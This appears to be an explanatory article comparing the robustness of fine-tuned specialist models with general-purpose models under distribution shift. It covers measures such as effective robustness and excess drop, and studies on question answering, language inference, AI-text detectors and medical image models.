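# How well narrow fine-tuned models hold up against general-purpose models when the data changes

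## What counts as a specialist, a generalist and a distribution shift?

Fine-tuning means further training an existing machine-learning model on data from a single task or subject. It usually raises the model's score on that task, often above that of a far larger general-purpose model without such training. Most of these scores come from test data that closely resembles the training data. Once the model is in use, the data changes, for example when customers arrive from another country or people start writing from their phones instead of filling in a web form. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift, and a model is robust to the extent that it performs as well after the shift as before.

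A shop might want software that gives each customer message one label from a fixed list, such as refund, delivery or account access, so that the right team answers it. Researchers call this task intent classification. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), a study of customer-support models, uses a public dataset for this task with 26,872 training messages, 818 evaluation messages and 27 labels. The shop can either train a model on messages its staff have already sorted, or describe the labels to a general-purpose model and ask it to choose one.

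### From base model to specialist

Both kinds of model start with pre-training, in which a developer trains a neural network on a very large and mixed body of text, usually to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that today's leading language models have more than a trillion weights and are pre-trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Later training stages use far less data, from narrower fields.

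Full fine-tuning continues training a base model on the task's own examples, here messages paired with their correct labels, and lets every weight change. The resulting model is a specialist. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the update as changing the base model's weights from Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself. A company with ten tasks therefore has to store ten complete models.

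LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix W₀ of size d × k becomes

W₀ + BA

where B has size d × r, A has size r × k, and r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so at the outset the model behaves exactly like its base. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, d is 12,288. A square matrix of that width holds about 151 million numbers; with r = 4, LoRA trains 98,304 numbers instead. By applying this to only some of GPT-3's matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

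*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each, which leaves 16 possible values per weight, and expands them to 16 bits whenever a calculation uses them. The memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights fell from more than 780 gigabytes to under 48, which fits on one graphics processor.

Full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA all produce specialists, and their scores on the training task can be nearly equal. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a text classifier for unsafe prompts, trained 15 times with LoRA and 15 times with full fine-tuning. LoRA reached 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, once each had a suitable learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights). Models with similar scores can still differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*,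 found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure.

A generalist does the task without any change to its weights. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only the message to sort and an instruction that lists the labels, perhaps with a line on what each one means. In-context learning adds solved examples to the prompt, say twenty messages with their correct labels. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples, about as many as the model's input could hold. The paper puts the usual requirement for fine-tuning at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Examples in a prompt don't change the weights, so the next prompt has to include them again. There are generalist image models too, such as CLIP, which can classify a picture from the class names alone.

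Chat models have usually had further training after pre-training, on many kinds of instructions. They still count as generalists here because nobody trained them specifically for the shop's task.

### Three comparisons that get confused

When someone reports that a specialist beat a generalist, or held up worse than one, the opponent may be any of three things.

The generalist may be the specialist's own base model. The two then have the same size, architecture and pre-training data, so any difference comes from how they were adapted to the task. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this design to compare how the same models learn artificial languages by fine-tuning and from examples in the prompt (at most 32 in the comparison across models). For most models, fine-tuning worked better on new strings from the language they had learned.

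Comparing a specialist with a generalist of equal size holds the running cost roughly constant, which matters to an organisation with one graphics card. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) gives an idea of how well small generalists sort messages. The best of 40 models was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a 2024 model with 7 billion weights, which had an aggregate score of 0.660 out of 1 over eight datasets. Only one model with fewer than 3 billion weights scored above 0.5. Two models of equal size may still have had very different pre-training, so a gap between their scores can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

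The comparison that attracts most attention is with a much larger frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time. The two models then differ in size, pre-training data, later training and method of adaptation all at once. Results also depend heavily on which models are chosen to represent each side. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compares a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with zero-shot use of Claude Haiku. On ATIS, a narrow set of air-travel queries, Claude Haiku was significantly less accurate and far more expensive. But Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap line, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Arora and colleagues in which the language models did better. On customer-service chatbots, the best of them scored about 8 points higher than a trained classifier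 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The classifier was a lightweight model that used sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text).

A frontier model's stability on new data isn't proof that fine-tuning made the specialist fragile, because that stability may come from the frontier model's size or the breadth of its training data. Similarly, a specialist's being less robust than its own base model doesn't mean a generalist would do better, because the specialist can still beat every generalist that the organization could afford to run.

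### Kinds of shift

The reference distribution is the kind of data that the specialist learned from. A shifted distribution is data for the same task that differs from it in some respect. Suppose the shop's specialist learned from last year's web-form messages:

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New source or domain | Where the text comes from | Transcripts of phone calls |
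| New time or place | When or where people write | Messages from the first customers in India |
| Rewording | The phrasing, while the meaning stays | "My parcel never came" becomes "Still no sign of what I ordered" |
| Deliberate alteration | The input itself, edited on purpose | "My parcle nevr came" |
| Out-of-scope query | The correct answer is missing from the list | "Are you hiring in Leeds?" |

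The cleanest experiments on a new data source change only the source. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did this with SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They repeated its original data collection procedure on New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, giving nearly identical instructions to the crowdworkers who wrote the questions.

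Shifts of time and place are harder to isolate because several things change at once. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. In an early prompt, a user asks for sentences with the word "impartial"; in a later one, a user gives a detailed template for generating image prompts. The paper compares sets of prompts using MAUVE, a similarity score from 0 to 1. Randomly drawn sets scored 0.96 against each other, while sets from different periods averaged 0.54 and sets from different regions scored 0.05.

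Seegmiller and Preum also fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on one set of prompts and tested them on another. They compared each model with a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on data from the same period, user group or region as the test, and GPT-4o judged which answers were better. Models with older training data lost 44% of these contests and won 37%. Models trained on a different group of users lost 87% and won 2%, although the user groups resembled each other slightly more than the periods did (0.61 on MAUVE). Within each kind of shift, they found that larger measured shifts tended to go with heavier losses. The difference between the period and user-group results doesn't fit that pattern, and part of it probably comes from the design, since both models in the time test learned from the earlier months. Both models in each contest were specialists,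 so the results don't show how a generalist would have done.

Over time, the correct labels can change as well as the inputs. The 2025 survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* gives the example of a word that used to signal displeasure and becomes slang for approval. A model that learned the old usage will misclassify the new one.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, distinguish natural shifts, which use unmodified images, from synthetic ones such as added noise, blur or simulated fog. Synthetic shifts are popular in tests because they are easy to produce and control, but they are a weak substitute for natural ones. Across 204 image models, robustness to synthetic shifts was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Rewording is a natural shift if customers happen to phrase things differently,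 and a synthetic one if a researcher rewrites their messages.

An out-of-scope query fits none of the labels a classifier can choose from, so any label it picks is wrong. Accuracy on these queries is meaningful only if the designer adds a "none of these" option or a confidence level below which the model declines to answer.

### Three measures

Acc_ref(f) is the accuracy of model f on reference data, and Acc_shift(f) is its accuracy on shifted data. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists two standard measures, Acc_shift(f) itself and the raw drop, Acc_ref(f) − Acc_shift(f).

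Accuracy on the new data and the size of the drop in accuracy can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose the shop's specialist sorts 90% of web-form messages and 75% of phone transcripts correctly, while a generalist sorts 80% and 72%. The specialist loses 15 points and the generalist only 8, but the specialist is still 3 points more accurate on phone transcripts. A shop that chose the model with the smaller drop would get the less accurate one.

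Taori and colleagues introduced a third measure, effective robustness, because accuracy on the original test gets in the way of both. A model that is better at the task will usually be better on shifted data too, and that alone shouldn't earn it the name of robust. So they asked how much accuracy a model has on shifted data beyond what its reference accuracy would predict:

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

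β is a trend fitted to ordinary models trained only on the reference data. Taori and colleagues fitted it to 78 such models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The fit works best when each accuracy x is converted to its log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)). On that scale, the models lie close to a straight line, and a model on the line has ρ = 0.

Suppose a few dozen ordinary classifiers trained on the shop's web-form messages follow a trend in which the odds of a correct answer on phone transcripts are a third of the odds on web-form messages. On that trend, the specialist's accuracy would fall from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to 75% (3 to 1), and the generalist's would fall from 80% (4 to 1) to 57% (4 to 3).

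| | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Raw drop | Predicted by β | Effective robustness ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 75% | 0 |
| Generalist | 80% | 72% | 8 points | 57% | +15 points |

The specialist does exactly as well as its reference score predicts. The generalist does far better than its score predicts but is still less accurate than the specialist. Effective robustness describes how a model behaves under a shift, but it isn't enough to decide which model to use.

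Taori and colleagues were aware of this and paired effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that an intervention brings to a given model. The two can have opposite signs. Image models that had been through adversarial training, which prepares them for deliberately misleading inputs, had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one test of neighbouring video frames. For ResNet50, a common image model, the average relative robustness on that test was −8.5 points. The models were well above the trend but got fewer frames right than they did without adversarial training.

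All of this depends on the trend existing. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general it is. They trained many models on one dataset and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on a reference test set, using a scale much like log-odds. Across 219 models, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy when the shifted set was a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test set. The figure was 98.4% when the shifted set was satellite images from later years. In detailed tests on several of the shifts, longer training, more data and different settings moved a model along the line but not above it.

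The line also fits some shifts poorly. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% reference accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance on that task) to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the slope, so that better reference accuracy goes with worse shifted accuracy. Without a good fit, β and ρ are arbitrary.

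The baseline needs a small change for language models, because nearly all of them are pre-trained on other text. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) fitted the baseline trend to models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD and used 15 other question-answering datasets as the shifted data.

### When the new test is simply harder

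A raw drop can also mislead because part of it may come from the new test being harder for anyone. Phone transcripts contain half-sentences and mishearings, and even the shop's own staff would get some of them wrong. In their question-answering study, Miller and colleagues report that human scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, a dataset built from CNN articles. A model's 10-point drop between the two may reflect only that difference in difficulty.

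Their own matched test sets show how a control helps to interpret a drop in score. The score here is a different form of F1, which measures the overlap in words between the given answer and the correct one. Across more than 100 models, the average score was lower than on Wikipedia passages by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers' own scores on the same kinds of questions fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. Difficulty that also affects people therefore explains about 3 of the 17 points the models lost on Amazon reviews.

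Few datasets come with a human score, but a generalist can take the same tests. The excess drop is the specialist's fall minus the generalist's fall on the same two test sets:

excess drop = [Acc_ref(s) − Acc_shift(s)] − [Acc_ref(g) − Acc_shift(g)]

where s is the specialist and g the generalist. In the shop's case it is 15 − 8 = 7 points. If a twentieth of the phone transcripts are too garbled for any model, the loss appears in both brackets and largely cancels.

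The correction is rough, because the same difficulty doesn't lower every model's accuracy by the same number of points. Suppose two ordinary classifiers both lie exactly on the shop's trend, and one falls from 90% to 75% while the other falls from 80% to 57%. Both have zero effective robustness, but the second loses 8 more points only because it started lower. An excess drop is most informative when the two models start at similar accuracy, and it should always appear with the four scores used to calculate it.

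### Why "in-distribution" is an awkward label

Much of the literature calls reference data "in-distribution" and shifted data "out-of-distribution". These terms suit a model trained from scratch on a single dataset. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) write of "reference" and "shifted" distributions instead, because a zero-shot model has not been trained on the reference data and calling that data "in-distribution" would be imprecise. The shop's web-form messages are in-distribution for its specialist, but they may or may not resemble something in a generalist's training data.

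Outsiders usually can't tell whether test data is new to a general-purpose model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes pre-training data as a weighted mixture of many sources that is usually opaque, and warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pre-training data. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), standard tests of new visual domains are too easy for large models, possibly because their pre-training data included the test material. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a way around the problem on a small scale, though nobody can do this with a frontier model. A language model was trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typos, so misspelled words would be new to it.

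The choice of reference set can reverse which models appear more robust. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from the web. The YFCC models had higher effective robustness when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models had higher effective robustness when the reference was a YFCC test set. Each group appeared more robust when the reference data was unfamiliar to it, because unfamiliar data lowers Acc_ref and therefore the predicted accuracy against which the model's actual accuracy is compared.

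To correct for this, Shi and colleagues predicted shifted accuracy from both reference sets at once. For models trained on LAION, another web collection, the average effective robustness then fell from about 6 points to zero. This finding weakens many claims about the robustness of broadly trained models. Some of the 15 points for the shop's generalist could also come from a reference test that suited it badly. But the method requires knowing everything each model was trained on, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be applied directly to large models with private training data.

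## Do fine-tuned models lose more accuracy than broad models on new data?

Fine-tuned models usually lose more accuracy than general-purpose models when the data changes. However, most of the studies that found this compared a small fine-tuned model with a much larger general-purpose one. In experiments that used the same model and the same examples for both methods, the difference shrank or disappeared.

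### Question answering

The broadest comparison is still by Awadalla and colleagues, who in 2022 tested more than 350 question-answering models with 11 million to 175 billion weights. All but the zero-shot models learned the task from SQuAD, through fine-tuning or examples in the prompt. The test data included 15 datasets from other sources, such as school exams, film plots, medical articles and *Jeopardy!* clues.

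Almost every model scored lower on those datasets than on SQuAD. Among fully fine-tuned models, the SQuAD score largely determined the average score on the other datasets, and architecture and size made little difference to this relationship. Zero-shot models and models that used in-context learning scored much higher on the other datasets than fully fine-tuned models with similar SQuAD scores.

However, the best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, and the two did about equally well on the other datasets. The fine-tuned model's accuracy therefore fell by roughly 10 points more, but a user who chose it would have lost no accuracy on the new data, on average.

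When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16, SQuAD scores rose but average effective robustness fell. Each model's size and pre-training stayed the same, so the decline must come from the fine-tuning. The models didn't necessarily get fewer of the unfamiliar questions right, because effective robustness can fall while accuracy on those questions rises.

The fine-tuning method also affected robustness. The usual method for SQuAD adds a new output layer that marks where the answer begins and ends in the passage. The alternative trains the model's existing weights to generate the answer as text. With few training examples, models that generated their answers were more robust than models with the new layer. Models tuned with LoRA or similar methods were no more robust than fully fine-tuned models.

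Some datasets differed from the average. On a second set of questions about Wikipedia, which is also the source of SQuAD, all models scored nearly as well as on SQuAD, so there was little robustness left to gain. On SearchQA, which pairs *Jeopardy!* clues with text from Google searches, most zero-shot and in-context models lost their advantage. Only GPT-J and OPT-175B, two of the larger general-purpose models of the time, kept it.

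The pattern on SQuAD doesn't carry over neatly to other tasks. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied sentiment analysis and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, on varying amounts of data and plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on reference data. Zero-shot models, which were not trained on any reference data, fell on or below the trend for BERT models fine-tuned with a prompt. These included text-davinci-001, an OpenAI model far larger than BERT.

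### Excess drop on five tasks

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested specialists and generalists on the same reference and shifted data, so the excess drop can be calculated. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one reference dataset and three shifted ones. The small specialists were fine-tuned versions of T5-base and, for entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text), DeBERTa-base. The most accurate generalist overall was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from late 2022, with solved examples from the reference dataset in its prompt. The table gives its scores and the small specialists' scores in percent, with shifted scores averaged across the three datasets.

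| Task | Specialist, reference | Specialist, shifted | Generalist, reference | Generalist, shifted | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 | 22.5 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 | 19.2 |
| Language inference | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 25.8 |
| Entity recognition | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 | 25.6 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 | 20.6 |

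The specialist's score fell about 19 to 26 points more than the generalist's on each of the five tasks. The generalist overtook the specialist on the shifted data in four tasks, and it scored higher on 9 of the 15 shifted datasets.

Entity recognition has one of the largest excess drops in the table, but the specialist was still more accurate than the generalist on all three of the task's shifted datasets. The generalist's average barely changed because it started at only 48.6. The specialist was also clearly more accurate on NewsQA (63.8 against 54.8) and on WANLI, a language-inference dataset (63.3 against 53.3).

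These figures probably overstate the typical gap. Yuan and colleagues wanted a demanding benchmark, and they picked shifted datasets partly because a fine-tuned model did badly on them, which makes any other kind of model look steadier by comparison. The generalists may also have been pre-trained on some of the public datasets. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and regard only data published after a model's training cut-off as a confirmed shift for such models. On toxic comments, the paper reports two slightly different sets of specialist scores, and using the other set reduces the excess drop from 19 points to about 14.

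BOSS adds more exceptions to the straight-line trend that effective robustness is based on. In language inference, Yuan and colleagues often found that as models improved on the reference data, their accuracy on the shifted data first fell and then rose. For one pair of toxic-comment datasets, models with higher accuracy on the reference data consistently had lower accuracy on the shifted data, which contained comments altered to mislead a classifier.

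LLaMA-7B, an open general-purpose model that Meta released in 2023, also had solved examples in its prompt, but it beat the small fine-tuned models on only 3 of the 15 shifted datasets. A company that replaced its fine-tuned classifier with a model like LLaMA-7B would mostly have lost accuracy on both old and new data.

### The same model on both sides

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, argued that earlier studies had blamed fine-tuning for differences that might come from model size. They pointed out that Awadalla and colleagues had not tested the effect of size on fine-tuned models beyond 1.5 billion weights, while their in-context models went up to 175 billion.

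Mosbach and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven OPT models from Meta, which have 125 million to 30 billion weights and were trained on the same data. They drew 16 language inference examples from one of two datasets, RTE or MNLI, and gave them to each model either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. They repeated this with ten different draws of examples.

The shifted test was part of HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. For example, "The clerk thanked the judge" has the same words as "The judge thanked the clerk" but doesn't follow from it. In ordinary inference data, a second sentence that shares many words with the first usually follows from it, but in HANS it follows only half the time, so a model that just counts shared words gets 50%.

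At sizes up to 2.7 billion weights, the two methods scored within about 3 points of each other on HANS, mostly because neither did much better than guessing. Fine-tuning was 8 to 12 points ahead at 6.7 and 13 billion, but the two were about level at 30 billion. Results were similar for Pythia, another family of open models, with fine-tuning significantly better on HANS at most sizes.

The same results show that comparing models of different sizes can lead to the opposite conclusion. With RTE examples, in-context learning in the 30-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on HANS than fine-tuning in the 125-million-parameter model, but 3 points lower than fine-tuning in a 13-billion-parameter model.

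The outcome depends partly on when training stops. When the researchers kept the version of each model that did best on reference data, only the largest fine-tuned models did well on HANS. Some smaller ones also did well when the researchers kept the version that did best on HANS. Choosing this way requires labelled examples of the new data. In a test with the 13-billion-parameter model, 50 random examples were enough to tell the good versions from the bad ones, which for the shop would mean labelling 50 phone transcripts.

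This study gives only limited evidence on the question. A model fine-tuned on 16 examples is barely specialised, and the experiments stopped at 128, far short of the thousands a company would typically use. HANS tests for only one kind of faulty shortcut, and customers' new ways of writing may cause quite different errors. OPT was also poor at learning from prompts. Given MNLI examples, even the largest model did well on HANS in only 4 of 10 runs. The study shows that fine-tuning needn't generalise worse than in-context learning, but its in-context results are too weak to represent a good generalist.

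Awadalla and colleagues (2022) found that effective robustness fell as the number of examples increased, whereas Mosbach and colleagues (2023) found that their larger models did better on HANS with more examples. These findings are compatible because effective robustness measures accuracy relative to a trend, while Mosbach and colleagues reported accuracy itself.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, published in April 2026, uses artificial languages to remove another complication, the chance that a model already knows the test material. In each language, grammar rules determine which strings of symbols, such as digits, are correct. The researchers taught the languages to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights and checked whether each model assigned higher probability to correct strings than to strings with a single error. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing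 to 1 for perfect separation.

With enough training examples (512, for instance), every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 on the language it had learned. In-context learning, with at most 32 examples in the prompt, averaged from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. The shifted test used languages with between one and five of the grammar rules changed. There, the fine-tuned models lost their lead and performed about as well as in-context learning. Both methods did well only on the nearest language, which had a single changed rule.

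This experiment compares learning methods cleanly, but it doesn't represent a deployed system well. Broad pre-training, the generalist's main advantage, does little to prepare a model for an invented grammar. Changing the grammar's rules also changes which strings are correct. That is a harsher shift than a new source of customer messages, where the correct label for a refund request stays the same.

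On MNLI, the same researchers found, as Mosbach and colleagues had, that fine-tuning did better on shifted data. They warn that models may already have seen such public datasets. They also criticise Awadalla and colleagues for fine-tuning for only 2 to 5 passes through the data, when their own experiments used up to 50. Longer training might have brought the fine-tuned question-answering models closer to the in-context models on new data, or made them even narrower.

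### How much size and breadth explain

BOSS also supports the argument about size. Besides T5-base, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-3B, a 3-billion-weight model from the same family. On language inference, the larger specialist scored only 1.2 points higher than T5-base on the reference data but averaged 6.4 points higher on the shifted data. It averaged 51.9% on the shifted data, close to text-davinci-003's 53.2%, and scored more than 19 points higher than text-davinci-003 on the reference data. The larger specialist also did better than the small one on shifted data in sentiment, toxic comments and question answering, but not in entity recognition, where the small specialist came from a different family.

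The fine-tuned T5-3B also beat zero-shot use of the same model on 13 of the 15 shifted datasets. T5 is a weak baseline without fine-tuning (it scores 46.6 on SQuAD, against 94.4 afterwards), but fine-tuning on one source still taught the model things about the task that helped on others. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) reports a similar result for Italian medical text. Fine-tuned models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters outperformed their untuned versions on unfamiliar datasets but still trailed the much larger Qwen3-32B.

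Larger fine-tuned models don't reliably hold up better on new data. Awadalla and colleagues saw no strong relation between size and effective robustness among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, although those were all small by later standards. Liu and colleagues compared five sizes of BERT and found that larger models were more robust on average in sentiment analysis but not in language inference or question answering. In one case, larger models were less robust. Models trained on single sentences from film reviews had trouble with full-length reviews, and the larger ones were more accurate on the sentences but not on the reviews.

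The most direct evidence on breadth is another experiment by Liu and colleagues. They took versions of RoBERTa pre-trained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens and fine-tuned each on the same tasks. Pre-training on more tokens improved average robustness in language inference and sentiment analysis. It made no significant difference to average robustness in question answering, though it helped on one set of medical questions.

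Few studies separate these causes. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes the effect of fine-tuning on accuracy on shifted data as little understood, and criticises earlier rankings of fine-tuned models for ignoring differences in reference accuracy and in the size and quality of the base models. The most likely explanation of the results so far is that much of a general-purpose model's robustness comes from its large, broadly trained base model, and that a fine-tuned model made from a comparable base would keep a good part of it. However, GPT models became less robust as their training examples increased, which shows that fine-tuning itself causes some of the loss.

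### Detectors of machine-written text

Detecting AI-written text is a severe test for fine-tuned models because both the topics and the AI models producing the text change constantly. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa detector on each of four benchmarks and tested every detector on all four. IntelLabs contains peer reviews of scientific papers. MAGE contains ten kinds of text written by people and by 27 language models. FAID contains academic writing, and MIRAGE covers five domains.

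Because false accusations are harmful, the table shows the share of machine-written text that each detector caught while wrongly flagging 1% of human text. Random guessing at that rate would catch 1% of machine-written text.

| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | **99.9%** | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | **80.1%** | 3.8% | 24.2% |
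| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | **92.4%** | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | **78.4%** |

The peer-review detector was almost perfect on its own benchmark and nearly useless on MAGE. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text caught 19.7% on MAGE, and all three detectors from other benchmarks did worse. But performance doesn't always fall on new data. The MIRAGE detector caught more on IntelLabs than on its own benchmark, presumably because machine-written peer reviews are easy to spot. The MAGE detector caught 80.1% on its own benchmark and 89.6% on HC3, an early collection of ChatGPT answers.

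In a milder test that changed only the topic, Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested them on the remaining one, using the same set of AI models throughout. The average detection rate fell to 58.8%, ranging from 86.6% on the easiest domain to 27.4% on the hardest. The detectors' confidence also stayed near 100%, and they gave 60.4% of the human-written texts from unfamiliar domains at least a 95% probability of being machine-written.

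A change of topic seems to hurt fine-tuned detectors more than a change in the AI model that wrote the text. On FAID, which sorts text into human, machine and mixed, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 93.7% on familiar material to 92.7% on academic text from new AI models and to 72.7% on English-test essays. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found the same pattern with detectors trained on ChatGPT answers from HC3. It used AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing. On HC3 questions, RoBERTa scored between 0.976 and 0.993 for each of five AI models absent from its training. On ELI5, a different set of questions and answers, DeBERTa fell to between 0.499 and 0.607. ELECTRA, trained on the same data, scored 0.910 to 0.968 on ELI5, so the size of the drop also depended on the base model.

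Varied training data can help too. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), an XGBoost classifier trained on the PAN CLEF benchmark scored an F1 of 96.9 on that benchmark but 67.2 on COLING, which covers more AI models, languages and domains. Classifiers trained on COLING scored about 80 on their own benchmark and 78 to 83 on PAN CLEF. XGBoost is based on decision trees, so its drop is evidence about narrow training data in general. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) found a similar asymmetry between two biomedical fact-checking datasets, SciFact and HealthVer. But the MAGE detector had the most varied training data of the four and still caught only 3.8% on FAID.

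Shen and colleagues didn't test a prompted general-purpose model on the same texts. Their table therefore shows that fine-tuned models lost accuracy, but not whether they lost more than a general-purpose model would have, or whether a shop or school would do better with a general-purpose model.

### Medical images and newer generalists

Medicine is one of the few fields where researchers have tested specialist models and fairly recent general-purpose models on the same unfamiliar data. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin et al., 2025) introduced MedVLMBench, which compares 18 image-and-text models on 12 datasets. Most of the medical models have a general-purpose counterpart of similar design, such as Google's Gemma-3 for MedGemma and LLaVA-1.5 for LLaVA-Med.

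The part relevant to distribution shift uses image types that were rare or missing in the specialists' medical training, such as certain retinal scans. Both groups of models first received light training on the new images. For diagnosis, this meant fitting a simple classifier on top of the frozen model. For answering questions about images, it meant applying LoRA and training the layer that connects the model's image and text parts.

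On question answering, the models that started from general-purpose training did better by 6 percentage points (P = 0.039). On diagnosis, their AUROC was 5 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.082). The evidence for a generalist advantage is therefore weak, and results from a single dataset can be misleading. On PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs, the best general-purpose model, BLIP-2, reached an AUROC of 86.7%, compared with 81.3% for the best medical model. But the test had only 56 images, and BLIP-2 had several times as many weights as most of the medical models in its family.

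Even a clear result would answer a slightly different question from the one about the shop. The extra training made the general-purpose models specialists too, and both groups had seen labelled examples of the new kind of image. The experiment therefore measures how good a starting point each model is for learning something new, rather than how well a finished specialist handles unfamiliar images without further training.

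Most of the medical models were also quite broad. BioMedCLIP, for example, was trained on 15.3 million captioned figures from the biomedical literature. That breadth may be why medical training sometimes helped on unfamiliar images. Without any extra training, the medical models beat related general-purpose models on question answering by 7 points (P = 0.013), and LLaVA-Med did well even on a type of retinal scan it hadn't been trained on. A model fine-tuned on one hospital's chest X-rays might do much worse.

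The newest general-purpose models that Zhong and colleagues tested were OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025 and since superseded. On MedXpertQA-MM, a hard and varied set of medical questions, o3 beat the smaller general-purpose models even after those models had received extra training. As in the 2023 comparison with text-davinci-003, the models differed in size, training and method, so the result can't be attributed to any one of these.

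*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that grade other models' answers. When no training data from the right domain was available, using a large model zero-shot worked better than fine-tuning one on data from another domain. One of the tests compares Latxa 70B with fine-tuned versions of itself, so model size can't explain the result. Fine-tuning slightly improved its grading of conciseness, readability and insight, but generally worsened its grading of logic and background knowledge, most clearly on logical correctness and factual accuracy.

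## Why does narrow fine-tuning make a model brittle?

Fine-tuning on a single dataset may teach a model shortcuts that work only in that dataset. It may also distort useful features from pre-training, erase other skills, or leave the model less able to learn from examples in a prompt. These problems can occur together, and few experiments separate them cleanly.

### Shortcuts in the training data

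A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the task itself. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), summarizing earlier research, explains that a model that relies on a shortcut does well on test data from the same source as its training data but fails when the source changes. HANS exposes one such shortcut, counting shared words. Fine-tuning encourages reliance on shortcuts because it reinforces anything that reduces errors on the training examples. Once the model gets a whole class of examples right by using a shortcut, those examples no longer push it to learn anything harder.

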